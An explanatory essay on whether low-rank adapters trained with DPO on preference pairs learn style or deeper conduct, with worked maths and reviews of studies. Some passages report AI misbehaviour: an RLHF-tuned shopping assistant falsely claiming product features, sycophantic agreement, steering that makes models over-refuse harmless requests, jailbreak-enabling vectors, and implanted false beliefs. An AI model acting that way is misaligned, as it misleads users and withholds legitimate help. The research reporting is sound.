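# What parameter-efficient fine-tuning learns from preference data

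## Preference data, low-rank adapters and the question

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. A common way to adjust it uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Since a large model has billions of weights, many teams leave them unchanged and train a small add-on instead. Methods like this are called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), and the most popular add-on is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

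A preference dataset might include a prompt that asks why ice floats on water. The chosen answer has a short heading and three numbered points, and it explains that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. The rejected answer is one block of text that claims ice floats because it is colder than water. The labeller may have preferred the first answer for its physics, its numbering or both, but the label is the same in every case. A model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to get the science right or to number its points. Either would help it tell chosen answers from rejected ones, and researchers disagree about which a model mainly learns when training changes only a small adapter.

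### How people make preference pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. A team starts with a model already trained to reproduce example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model produces two answers to each prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. Both answers therefore share the model's habits and gaps. If neither answer contains a certain fact, the model cannot learn that fact from the pair.

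The labels also reflect the tastes of the people who give them. OpenAI used about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers for InstructGPT, an early model it trained on human rankings (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

Other teams write or generate both answers to fit a chosen contrast. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an angry reply and a neutral reply to the same query. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses pairs in which one answer seeks a relationship with the user and the other avoids it. The angry and neutral replies can give identical advice, whereas seeking a relationship changes how the model treats the user. Training on either kind of pair is called training on preference data, but a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

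### From a choice to a training signal

To turn choices into something a model can train on, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a reward, a single number for how good labellers find it, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

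Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected answer and $r$ the reward. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The model also doesn't represent why an answer earns its reward, so a point gained through tidy numbering counts as much as a point gained through correct physics.

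Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this assumption in two steps. First, a separate reward model learns to predict the labellers' choices. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, the reference model. This penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model can drift into text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

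Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For any reward, the penalised problem above has a known best solution, which is simplest to write in logarithms:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

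The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales them so that they add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ would be very costly to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and disappears when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains, in the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, is a loss that needs only the model, the reference and the pairs. It gives each answer an implicit reward $s_\theta$ and compares the two answers of a pair:

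$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$$\text{loss on one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO minimises the average of this loss over the preference pairs in the dataset. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training can change. This set includes every weight in full fine-tuning, but only the adapter's weights when an adapter is used. The implicit reward of an answer is positive when the model being trained gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does.

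At the first step the model and the reference are usually identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The push is strongest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and it weakens as the chosen answer's reward rises further above the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

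The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from the reference to satisfy a given preference. Suppose the implicit rewards of two answers should differ by one point. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7, relative to the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a rise of about 5% per token over 200 tokens is enough to produce this larger factor. A smaller $\beta$ therefore permits larger departures from the reference. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini at four settings from 2 down to 0.05, reports the reciprocal of the usual constant, so a larger $\beta$ in that paper means a stronger push.

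Public preference datasets often contain answers from another model, whose SFT version may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model to reproduce the chosen answers. This bears on the dispute over style, because a model prepared this way has already been trained on formatting such as numbered points before it is trained on any comparisons.

### How a low-rank adapter works

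Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix takes in a hidden state, the vector of numbers with which the model represents the text at one position and layer, and produces another vector. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze such a matrix $W$ and add a trained correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank (unrelated to the reward above), and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original. This is convenient for DPO because switching the adapter off restores the original model, which can serve as the reference. After training, a developer can add the correction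 to $W$, so the model runs as fast as before.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ each hold 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536 trained numbers, or 0.39% of the matrix's size. In general, the number trained is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two side lengths. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains this count using the same sizes. Settings vary a good deal in practice. *OI-Bench* (2026) describes a DPO run with rank 64, an $\alpha$ of 16 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, with adapters on all the attention matrices (which combine information from different positions) and on the feed-forward matrices (which process each position separately). At rank 64, the matrix above would have 524,288 trained numbers, about 3% of its size.

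Low rank limits the number of directions in which the adapter can change a layer's output, but not what those directions represent. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms. In each term, a row of $A$ measures how much of some pattern the incoming hidden state contains, and a column of $B$ gives the direction of the resulting change. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering, because the size of each change depends on the input. An adapter could therefore, in principle, change the answers to questions about medicine and leave the answers to questions about cooking as they were.

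Hu and colleagues chose this design because they hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, with supervised training on ordinary language tasks, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full matrix had a rank as high as 12,288. The design works with any training objective, so teams could also use it on preference pairs, but its success on supervised tasks does not establish how well it works on preference data.

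### Other small add-ons

Several other PEFT methods recur in the evidence.

BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds after its matrix multiplications. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) used supervised training to tune less than 0.1% of the parameters of BERT, an older text-analysis model, along with a small output classifier for each task.

Prefix tuning places trained vectors in front of the prompt, where they act as "virtual tokens" that the model can attend to. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained prefixes with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, also on supervised examples.

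A steering vector is a fixed vector that developers add to a model's hidden states at some layer. Many teams compute one by averaging differences between hidden states. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead train the vector on preference pairs, using a loss modelled on DPO and keeping all the model's weights frozen. Their method, BiPO, randomly flips the vector's sign during training so that adding the vector promotes the target behaviour and subtracting it promotes the opposite.

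Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) also edits hidden states, but the edit depends on the hidden state and stays within a few trained directions. *ReFT* (2024) reports that its main variant needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a steering vector has 4,097 trained parameters and a rank-4 ReFT edit has 32,769, according to the formulas in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026).

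These methods are useful comparisons for LoRA. A steering vector adds the same vector to the model's activations for every prompt, so whatever it achieves on preference pairs doesn't require the trained parameters to respond to the prompt. Anything more that an adapter achieves must come from its greater flexibility.

### Two hypotheses

According to the surface hypothesis, an adapter trained on preference pairs mainly learns how preferred answers look, including their length, layout and tone. The reasoning is that pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and skills, so a small correction at the end can do little more than change how they are presented. Ben-Zaken and colleagues raised an early form of this question when they asked whether fine-tuning teaches new capabilities or exposes existing ones. They found that training only the bias terms performed comparably to full fine-tuning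 on small and medium-sized datasets, and took this as support for the view that fine-tuning exposes existing capabilities. But exposing a capability can change more than style. For example, if a model already knew the physics of ice but states it only after tuning, the tuning has changed what the model asserts.

A more mathematical argument for the surface view starts from DPO's effect on hidden states. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes this effect as roughly adding one fixed direction, $h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^*$, where $h_0(x)$ is the original hidden state, $d^*$ is the direction and $\alpha$ here is the strength of the shift. A uniform shift fits a general change of manner better than a set of new judgements about particular questions. The approximation is weaker than it looks, though, because the underlying identity holds exactly only at the position where the two answers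 first diverge. *MetaSteer* also acknowledges that the identity does not imply a common direction across examples when the competing tokens vary, as they nearly always do in a varied dataset.

Training can also improve a model's presentation, and so its scores, without adding knowledge. Türkoğlu describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who trained a model on selected conversations. A GPT-4 judge then scored the model higher on a conversation test, but the model's results on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed little. The training used example conversations with no rejected answers, so the experiment doesn't show what training on preference pairs does.

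The rival hypothesis is that adapters trained on preference pairs change the model's conduct, meaning what it asserts, recommends, refuses or does. Preference training can do this when no adapter restricts it. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained by RLHF after an SFT stage, added unsupported information in 21% of cases on summary and question-answering tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may come from the SFT stage, but it is a change in what the model asserts rather than in layout.

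Training only a few thousand parameters can also change a model's behaviour, including whether it refuses a request. Cao and colleagues report that single steering vectors trained on preference pairs shifted truthfulness and hallucination, and could either help or block jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. However, their pairs contrasted the target behaviour with its opposite, and everyday preference data seldom isolate one behaviour so cleanly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that their method, BiPO, fails on more drastic changes of behaviour because its loss treats the two directions of the vector as symmetric.

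Both hypotheses could be right about different datasets. They also depend on what counts as style, which is roughly any feature an editor could remove without changing what an answer asserts, recommends or does.

### Three possible causes of a superficial result

Suppose a team trains an adapter on pairs like the one about ice, and the tuned model now explains in three neat points that ice floats because it is cold. The adapter, the data or the objective could equally be at fault. An experiment can separate their effects only if it changes one and keeps the other two fixed.

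If the two answers in each pair differ only in tone, as an angry and a neutral version of the same advice do, the model can learn only tone from them, even if training updates every weight. The ice pair is harder to interpret because the preferred answer is more accurate and also has a heading and numbering. A team can separate the two effects by training one model on pairs where the rejected answer has been given the same heading and numbering, so that only the physics differs, and a second model on pairs that differ only in layout.

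The DPO objective may favour surface features even when the preference pairs contain more. The gradient from a pair shrinks once the implicit reward ranks the preferred answer well above the rejected one. If numbering alone achieves that, further training on the pair does little to teach the physics. Length also matters, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026), which trained a steering vector on tutoring dialogues with a DPO-style loss, notes that longer utterances can contribute larger margins, and that the resulting vector made the model too inclined to keep writing rather than stop.

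Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, found that DPO also learns some behaviours sooner than others. They trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, which turns hidden states into token probabilities. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement, and each persona had 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that did not. The loss fell faster for personas whose two groups of statements lay further apart in the model's hidden states. When the model trained on two behaviours together, the one with the higher priority under their theory improved faster. DPO might well learn layout before facts, because a difference in layout takes much the same form across topics, while a factual difference takes a new form in almost every pair. This is an extrapolation, since Im and Li compared prompts with one-word answers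 and no layout, and they trained no adapter. The direct test is to keep the same pairs and adapter and change only the loss.

**The number of trained parameters.** A small adapter may have room for a few general habits but not for thousands of separate corrections. Size alone is a less likely cause than it seems, given what single vectors can do. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, though its experiments used SFT and reinforcement learning rather than DPO. To test this cause, a team could train all the weights on the same pairs with the same loss. If the fully tuned model also gives wrong explanations in numbered form, the adapter is not the cause. If only the adapter fails, its size is the likely cause, and raising the rank from 8 to 64 should narrow the gap.

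## What separates style from deeper behavioural change

Before running any of these comparisons, a team has to decide which changes in the tuned model's answers count as style. Under the rough definition above, a feature is style if an editor can remove it without changing the substance of the answer, and this test settles most cases. Turning three numbered points about ice into a paragraph leaves the physics intact, so the numbering is style. Replacing "ice is less dense than water" with "ice is colder than water" changes what the answer claims, even though the two sentences look similar.

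### Applying the rewriting test

A difference in length can reflect style or deeper behaviour. Cutting repetition from an answer changes only its style, whereas cutting a warning about a drug interaction changes what it recommends. People's reasons for preferring an answer often don't distinguish the two. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o infer those reasons for 18,319 choices between two chatbot answers. It listed clarity for 48% of the choices and thoroughness for 39%, but either word can describe a tidier layout or a better explanation.

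Refusals involve both style and conduct. Shortening "I'm so sorry, but I'm afraid I can't help with that" to "No" changes the style, but the user still has no answer. The decision to refuse is conduct, because reversing it would require writing the missing answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in three finished chat models without training them further. They took 11 groups of prompts that call for a refusal or wrongly trigger one, and computed how the average hidden state for each group differed from the average for ordinary prompts. Adding any of the resulting directions to the hidden states raised refusal rates in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Some differences in how a model refuses go beyond style. For example, one response might cite a policy while another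 asks for a missing detail, which gives the user a way forward.

Agreeing with a user's mistake is also a matter of behaviour rather than style, because it affects the substance of the answer. An editor could delete "What a great question!" without changing the answer, but not the claim that London is the capital of France. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which advice from a flattering chatbot made people less likely to apologise and more convinced that they were right. Participants preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad, so a preference label can reward agreement as well as a pleasant tone.

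### Cases without a clean verdict

Hedges are harder to sort, because a hedge is content when it conveys how likely or how general something is, and two careful editors can disagree about whether a particular "may" does so. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." Deleting "may" and "in some cases" makes the claim stronger. In "it may be worth noting that ice floats", "may" carries no information about ice.

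The test can misclassify step-by-step working as only a format. An editor can delete the working from a finished solution without changing the final answer, but a model generates each token from the ones before it, so without the working it might have reached a different answer. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give an example in which a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Llama-2 ignores the quantities, adds the three prices and answers $203. The researchers then adjusted only its output layer to imitate the chat version of the model. The adjusted model wrote out the three products correctly but added them up wrongly, answering $894 instead of $694. On a set of maths problems, the adjustment raised the 7B model's accuracy from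 4% to 14%, compared with 23% for the chat model.

The test therefore needs two versions. The first removes the working from a finished answer to see what it adds to the text. Because this can't show how the working contributes to the result, the second makes the model answer without any working.

Fine-tuning a model on warmer replies can change what it asserts as well as its style. Warmth in a text is style, because an editor can delete the sympathetic phrases from a reply and leave its advice intact. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on the warm replies by SFT, using LoRA for the four models with public weights and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Across tests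 of factual knowledge, medical reasoning and resistance to disinformation, the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief along with the question, it rose by 11 points.

Rewriting and fine-tuning alone are unlikely to explain the rise in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, the effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm rewrites may also have softened some claims, changing the content of the data as well as its style. The test with cold replies can't rule this out, because a rewriter aiming for directness has no reason to soften anything. However, instructing two of the models to be warm, without training, also raised errors, though less consistently, so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on flaws in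 the rewritten replies.

### When the editor is a language model

In practice the editor is usually another language model, and its edits rarely remove style while leaving content intact. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question, which is a change in what the essays assert. An edit can also remove too little of the style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could identify which model had written a text about as accurately after another model had paraphrased or translated it, but less accurately after another model had summarised it. Either paraphrasing leaves much of the style in place, or the models also differ in content.

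Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with unwanted edits by rewriting twice. Suppose a team wants to know how much a reward model values numbering, and it has an unnumbered answer $y$ that contains a typo. The editing model adds numbers to produce $y'$, and corrects the typo along the way. A comparison of $y'$ with $y$ would credit the numbering with the reward for correct spelling. So the editing model removes the numbers again to produce $y''$, which keeps the correct spelling, and the team averages this difference over many answers:

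$$r(x, y') - r(x, y'')$$

The typo doesn't affect the comparison, because neither version has it. The method assumes that unwanted edits are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the feature under study. The method also works for features other than style. One example changes a film review's sentiment by turning "worst movie" into "best movie", which reverses the verdict. So someone still has to check that $y'$ and $y''$ make the same claims before attributing a difference in reward to style.

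### Five meanings of "deep"

Researchers who call a change deep can mean at least five things, each with its own test.

| Sense of "deep" | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| The change concerns content | The tuned and original models' answers still differ after an editor strips the style from both |
| It depends on context as it should | The behaviour appears on prompts that call for it, but not on similar prompts that don't |
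| It holds in new situations | The behaviour appears on topics and tasks unlike the training examples |
| It alters computation before the output layer | Training the output layer alone can't reproduce the change, and reversing the changes in earlier layers removes it |
| It persists | The behaviour survives counterarguments, adversarial prompts or later training |

Fine-tuning can change the content of a model's responses without making that change depend on context as it should. When Joad and colleagues steered their models more strongly, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. Refusing is a behaviour, but a model that refuses everything isn't distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones. Preference-tuned models also need to be tested on harmless prompts that look dangerous, because a higher refusal rate on dangerous prompts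 means little without that comparison.

A stylistic change can also carry over to new situations. A model that learns to number its points in answers about science may well do the same when the topic is cooking or law. Tests on unfamiliar prompts therefore have to score the claims or actions in the answers.

Refusal also shows that a large change in conduct can be simple inside the model. Chen and colleagues' output-layer adjustment eliminated unsafe responses on a safety benchmark, matching the chat model, although every layer that processes the request stayed frozen. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, and they use this adjustment to measure it. The refusals are therefore superficial by their definition, even though they count as conduct under the rewriting test. These descriptions are compatible, but readers of this literature need to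 know which sense of "superficial" a writer means.

Behaviour that holds in new situations does not always persist when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When they put a claim in instructions before the conversation, the model used it even in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often abandoned the claim when a second model argued against it.

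A model's resistance to argument and its resistance to later training need separate tests, because an argument leaves the weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety behaviour.

### Behaving and believing

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger contrast in *D-STEER*. They claim that DPO teaches models to behave as if they believed in aligned values, without believing in them. Testing this claim requires an account of what belief would add to behaviour.

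*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from other representational states by its standard of correctness, which is that a belief should be true. On this account, a model could believe that ice is less dense than water, but a habit of numbering points isn't a belief because it can't be true or false. Values are harder to classify, since it isn't obvious that a preference for honesty can be either. Slocum and colleagues ran some of the most thorough tests of belief, but they covered only factual claims.

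Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents "ice floats" as true represents "ice does not float" as false. It should take the same form across subjects, and it should affect what the model writes. They look inside the model because its behaviour offers less evidence of belief than a person's does. A researcher can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a bet, but this is less informative for a model because it can't collect the winnings.

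The usual tool for examining a model's internals is a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test whether some information can be read from them. Probes can mislead too. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but whose accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the data included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

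Output scores alone can't show whether training changed a model's style or something deeper, because different internal states can produce the same answers. Suppose training on preference pairs about ice raises the share of correct explanations. The model may have come to represent ice as less dense than water, or it may have represented this all along and only now started to state it. It may also have learned to use the word "density" because labellers like it.

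Liang and colleagues tried to measure the gap between a model's claims and its beliefs. They tested Llama-3-8B as a shopping assistant before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the model had information that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present in 12% of cases before the training and 68% after. Its claims also diverged from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. However, they estimate belief from the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice reply, which is itself an output. The result suggests that the model still had the information, but it is weaker evidence that the multiple-choice answer was the model's belief.

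Slocum and colleagues gave models false claims in two ways. They either stated the claims in instructions or used LoRA to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web documents. The training objective was next-token prediction, as in pretraining. The trained models usually applied the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Standard truth probes mostly classified the false claims as true in both the trained models and those that had only received instructions, and only the challenges clearly separated the two groups.

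Even trained beliefs could be inconsistent across tasks. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but labelled it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. These experiments show that an adapter can implant something close to a belief, but they used documents instead of preference pairs, so they leave open whether preference data can do the same.

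For refusals, the nearest equivalent of a belief is a judgement that the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three fully trained chat models represent this judgement separately from the decision to refuse. At the last token of the user's request, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that end the input, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

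The researchers then took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the models whether each one could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represented harmfulness. An adapter trained on refusal pairs might likewise change how often a model refuses without changing which requests it represents as dangerous. Testing this would require measuring both before and after training.

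## What the preference labels reward

Before blaming an adapter for learning only formatting, a team should check how much of that result the preference pairs would produce by themselves.

### Why formatting can outweigh correctness

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs like the one about ice. In each pair, one answer is better formatted and one, possibly the same one, is more accurate. The chosen answer is both better formatted and more accurate in 76 pairs, only better formatted in 15, only more accurate in 5, and neither in 4.

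A Bradley-Terry model with just two weights can describe these choices:

$$P(\text{an answer wins}) = \sigma(w_f\, d_f + w_c\, d_c)$$

Here $d_f$ is +1 if the answer is the better formatted of the two and −1 if it is the worse, and $d_c$ is defined the same way for correctness. Two win rates determine the best weights. In 80 pairs, one answer is better on both counts and wins 76 times (95%), so the weights must sum to $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. In the other 20 pairs, one answer is well formatted but wrong and the other is plain but right. The well-formatted answer wins 15 times (75%), so the weight for formatting must exceed the weight for correctness by $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$. The weights are therefore 2.02 for formatting and 0.92 for correctness.

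Formatting gets more than twice the weight of correctness, although it predicts the labels only slightly better. Always picking the better-formatted answer matches 91 of the 100 choices, and always picking the more accurate answer matches 81. But the two rules disagree on only 20 pairs, and the better-formatted answer was preferred in 15 of them.

The annotators in this example do care about correctness. A well-formatted answer loses to a plain one 25% of the time when it is the less accurate of the two, but 5% of the time when it is the more accurate. They may even care about correctness alone, but checking the physics takes more effort than spotting a numbered list. If they noticed only one error in four, chose the right answer whenever they did, and otherwise went by layout, they would pick the formatted wrong answer in 15 of the 20 conflicting pairs, exactly as they do here.

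Learning correctness also reduces the loss only slightly once a model has learned formatting. With both weights at zero, the average loss is 0.69. Learning only formatting can reduce it to 0.30, and learning both features can reduce it to 0.27. Formatting alone therefore achieves 93% of the possible reduction, compared with 49% for correctness alone.

Correctness still has a positive weight, so the best answer under this reward is both right and well formatted. The reward causes trouble on questions that are hard for the model, because the model can gain 2.02 points by numbering any answer but gains the other 0.92 only by getting the physics right.

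### Which differences a model learns first

The weights of 2.02 and 0.92 describe a model trained until the loss stops falling. Teams often stop DPO after a single pass through the data, so how fast a model learns each feature matters too. Im and Li's persona experiment found that DPO learns some behaviours sooner than others, which they attribute to how distinguishable each behaviour is. For each behaviour, they take the average final hidden state for statements that fit it and subtract the average for statements that don't. The longer the resulting vector, $b_i$, the more distinguishable the behaviour.

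When a model trains on several behaviours together, the first DPO update to its output layer is proportional to the average of these vectors, $\bar b$. The benefit to each behaviour depends on how far its own vector overlaps with that average, which Im and Li express as a priority level:

$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\lVert \bar b \rVert\, \lVert b_* \rVert}$$

The vector $b_*$ is the longest of the set. Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular vectors of lengths 4 and 1. Their priority levels are 0.97 and 0.06, so the first update helps the more distinguishable behaviour 16 times as much as the other. The ratio is 16 rather than 4 because a longer vector contributes more to the average and also overlaps with it more.

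The persona experiment trained only the output layer, as the theory assumes. Im and Li repeated it with full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, again using DPO on the persona statements, and found the same pattern. The effect therefore doesn't depend on freezing the rest of the model, though neither experiment used an adapter.

DPO also moved the two groups of statements further apart in the hidden states, which made later training faster. When Im and Li reversed the labels, models already tuned with DPO learned the reversed preferences faster than the original models did.

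The same idea applies to formatting. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, each chosen answer adds numbering and corrects a different fact. If numbering always shifts the hidden state by one unit in the same direction, and each correction shifts it by one unit in a direction of its own, then the average shift over all pairs is 1 unit towards numbering and 0.01 towards each correction. The first update therefore moves the model 100 times as far towards numbering as towards any single correction.

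The gap would be smaller if the corrections shared something, for example if hidden states represented true statements differently from false ones on every subject. The truth probes that failed on negated sentences are a reason not to count on this. The calculation also extrapolates from Im and Li's one-word answers.

### Reading a preference dataset before training

Real answers differ in many more than two ways, so researchers first have to find out which differences the labels follow. Length was an early concern. In 2024, Park, Rafailov and colleagues designed a loss to stop answers from growing longer during post-training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) likens one of its methods to that loss. The paper also cites an example of excessive styling, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's community forum about the overuse of bold text.

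Researchers have to suspect that a feature such as length or bold text matters before they can measure it. Other methods look for the relevant differences in the data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives principles from a set of preferences and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. People can then read the principles and check them for bias. Principles stated in words can still be ambiguous, as "clarity" was in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues.

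A more detailed approach is to examine how a model represents the two answers. Bhalla and colleagues credit Movva, Milli and colleagues with similar work in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), which learns interpretable descriptions of preference data. Bhalla and colleagues add a test in which they train a model on the same data and check whether it changes as the descriptions predict.

Bhalla and colleagues used Dolci, an open dataset that the Allen Institute for AI made for its Olmo models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B by SFT on 2.15 million Dolci examples, then ran DPO for one pass over Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs. The labels on these pairs come largely from heuristics and an automated judging pipeline, so they show what a set of preference labels can reward but are only indirect evidence about people's tastes.

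These runs probably trained all the weights, because the paper describes the data, learning rates and batch sizes used for DPO but mentions no LoRA adapter or rank. The learning rate of $10^{-7}$ also suggests full fine-tuning, since adapters usually train with much higher learning rates. The results are therefore evidence about preference data and DPO, and an adapter trained on the same pairs could behave differently.

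Bhalla and colleagues compared the answers using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Each feature may match a recognisable concept, such as bold text or religious doctrine. Their SAE had about 65,000 features. Several features often correspond to parts of one concept, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

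They then scored every cluster on every pair. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in only the chosen answer, −1 if it is in only the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average over its features. For example, if six of a cluster's ten features pass the threshold only in the chosen answer, one only in the rejected answer and three in both, the cluster scores (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

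The researchers sorted the pairs into 512 topic groups to find out where in the dataset a concept helps an answer win. They grouped the pairs by the features that appear in either answer and ignored which answer the label favours, because using the label would have built the result into the groups. For each group, they compared a cluster's average score in that group with its average in the rest of the dataset, and kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

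This comparison removes any advantage that chosen answers have across the whole dataset. Longer answers tend to activate more features, so if the chosen answers are usually longer, many clusters will appear to favour them. Subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset corrects for that. The ranking of topic groups therefore doesn't measure how much length or formatting matters overall.

Bhalla and colleagues also selected prompts that share a concept and looked for the features that distinguish the chosen answers to those prompts from the rejected ones. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless requests for advice. A count of refusals across the whole dataset would combine the two.

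Both analyses predict how DPO will change the model. To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and measured how much each cluster's activity changed. The predictions from the analysis by answer features accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and those from the analysis by prompt accounted for 58% ($R^2 = 0.58$). The second figure is probably lower because many of the prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

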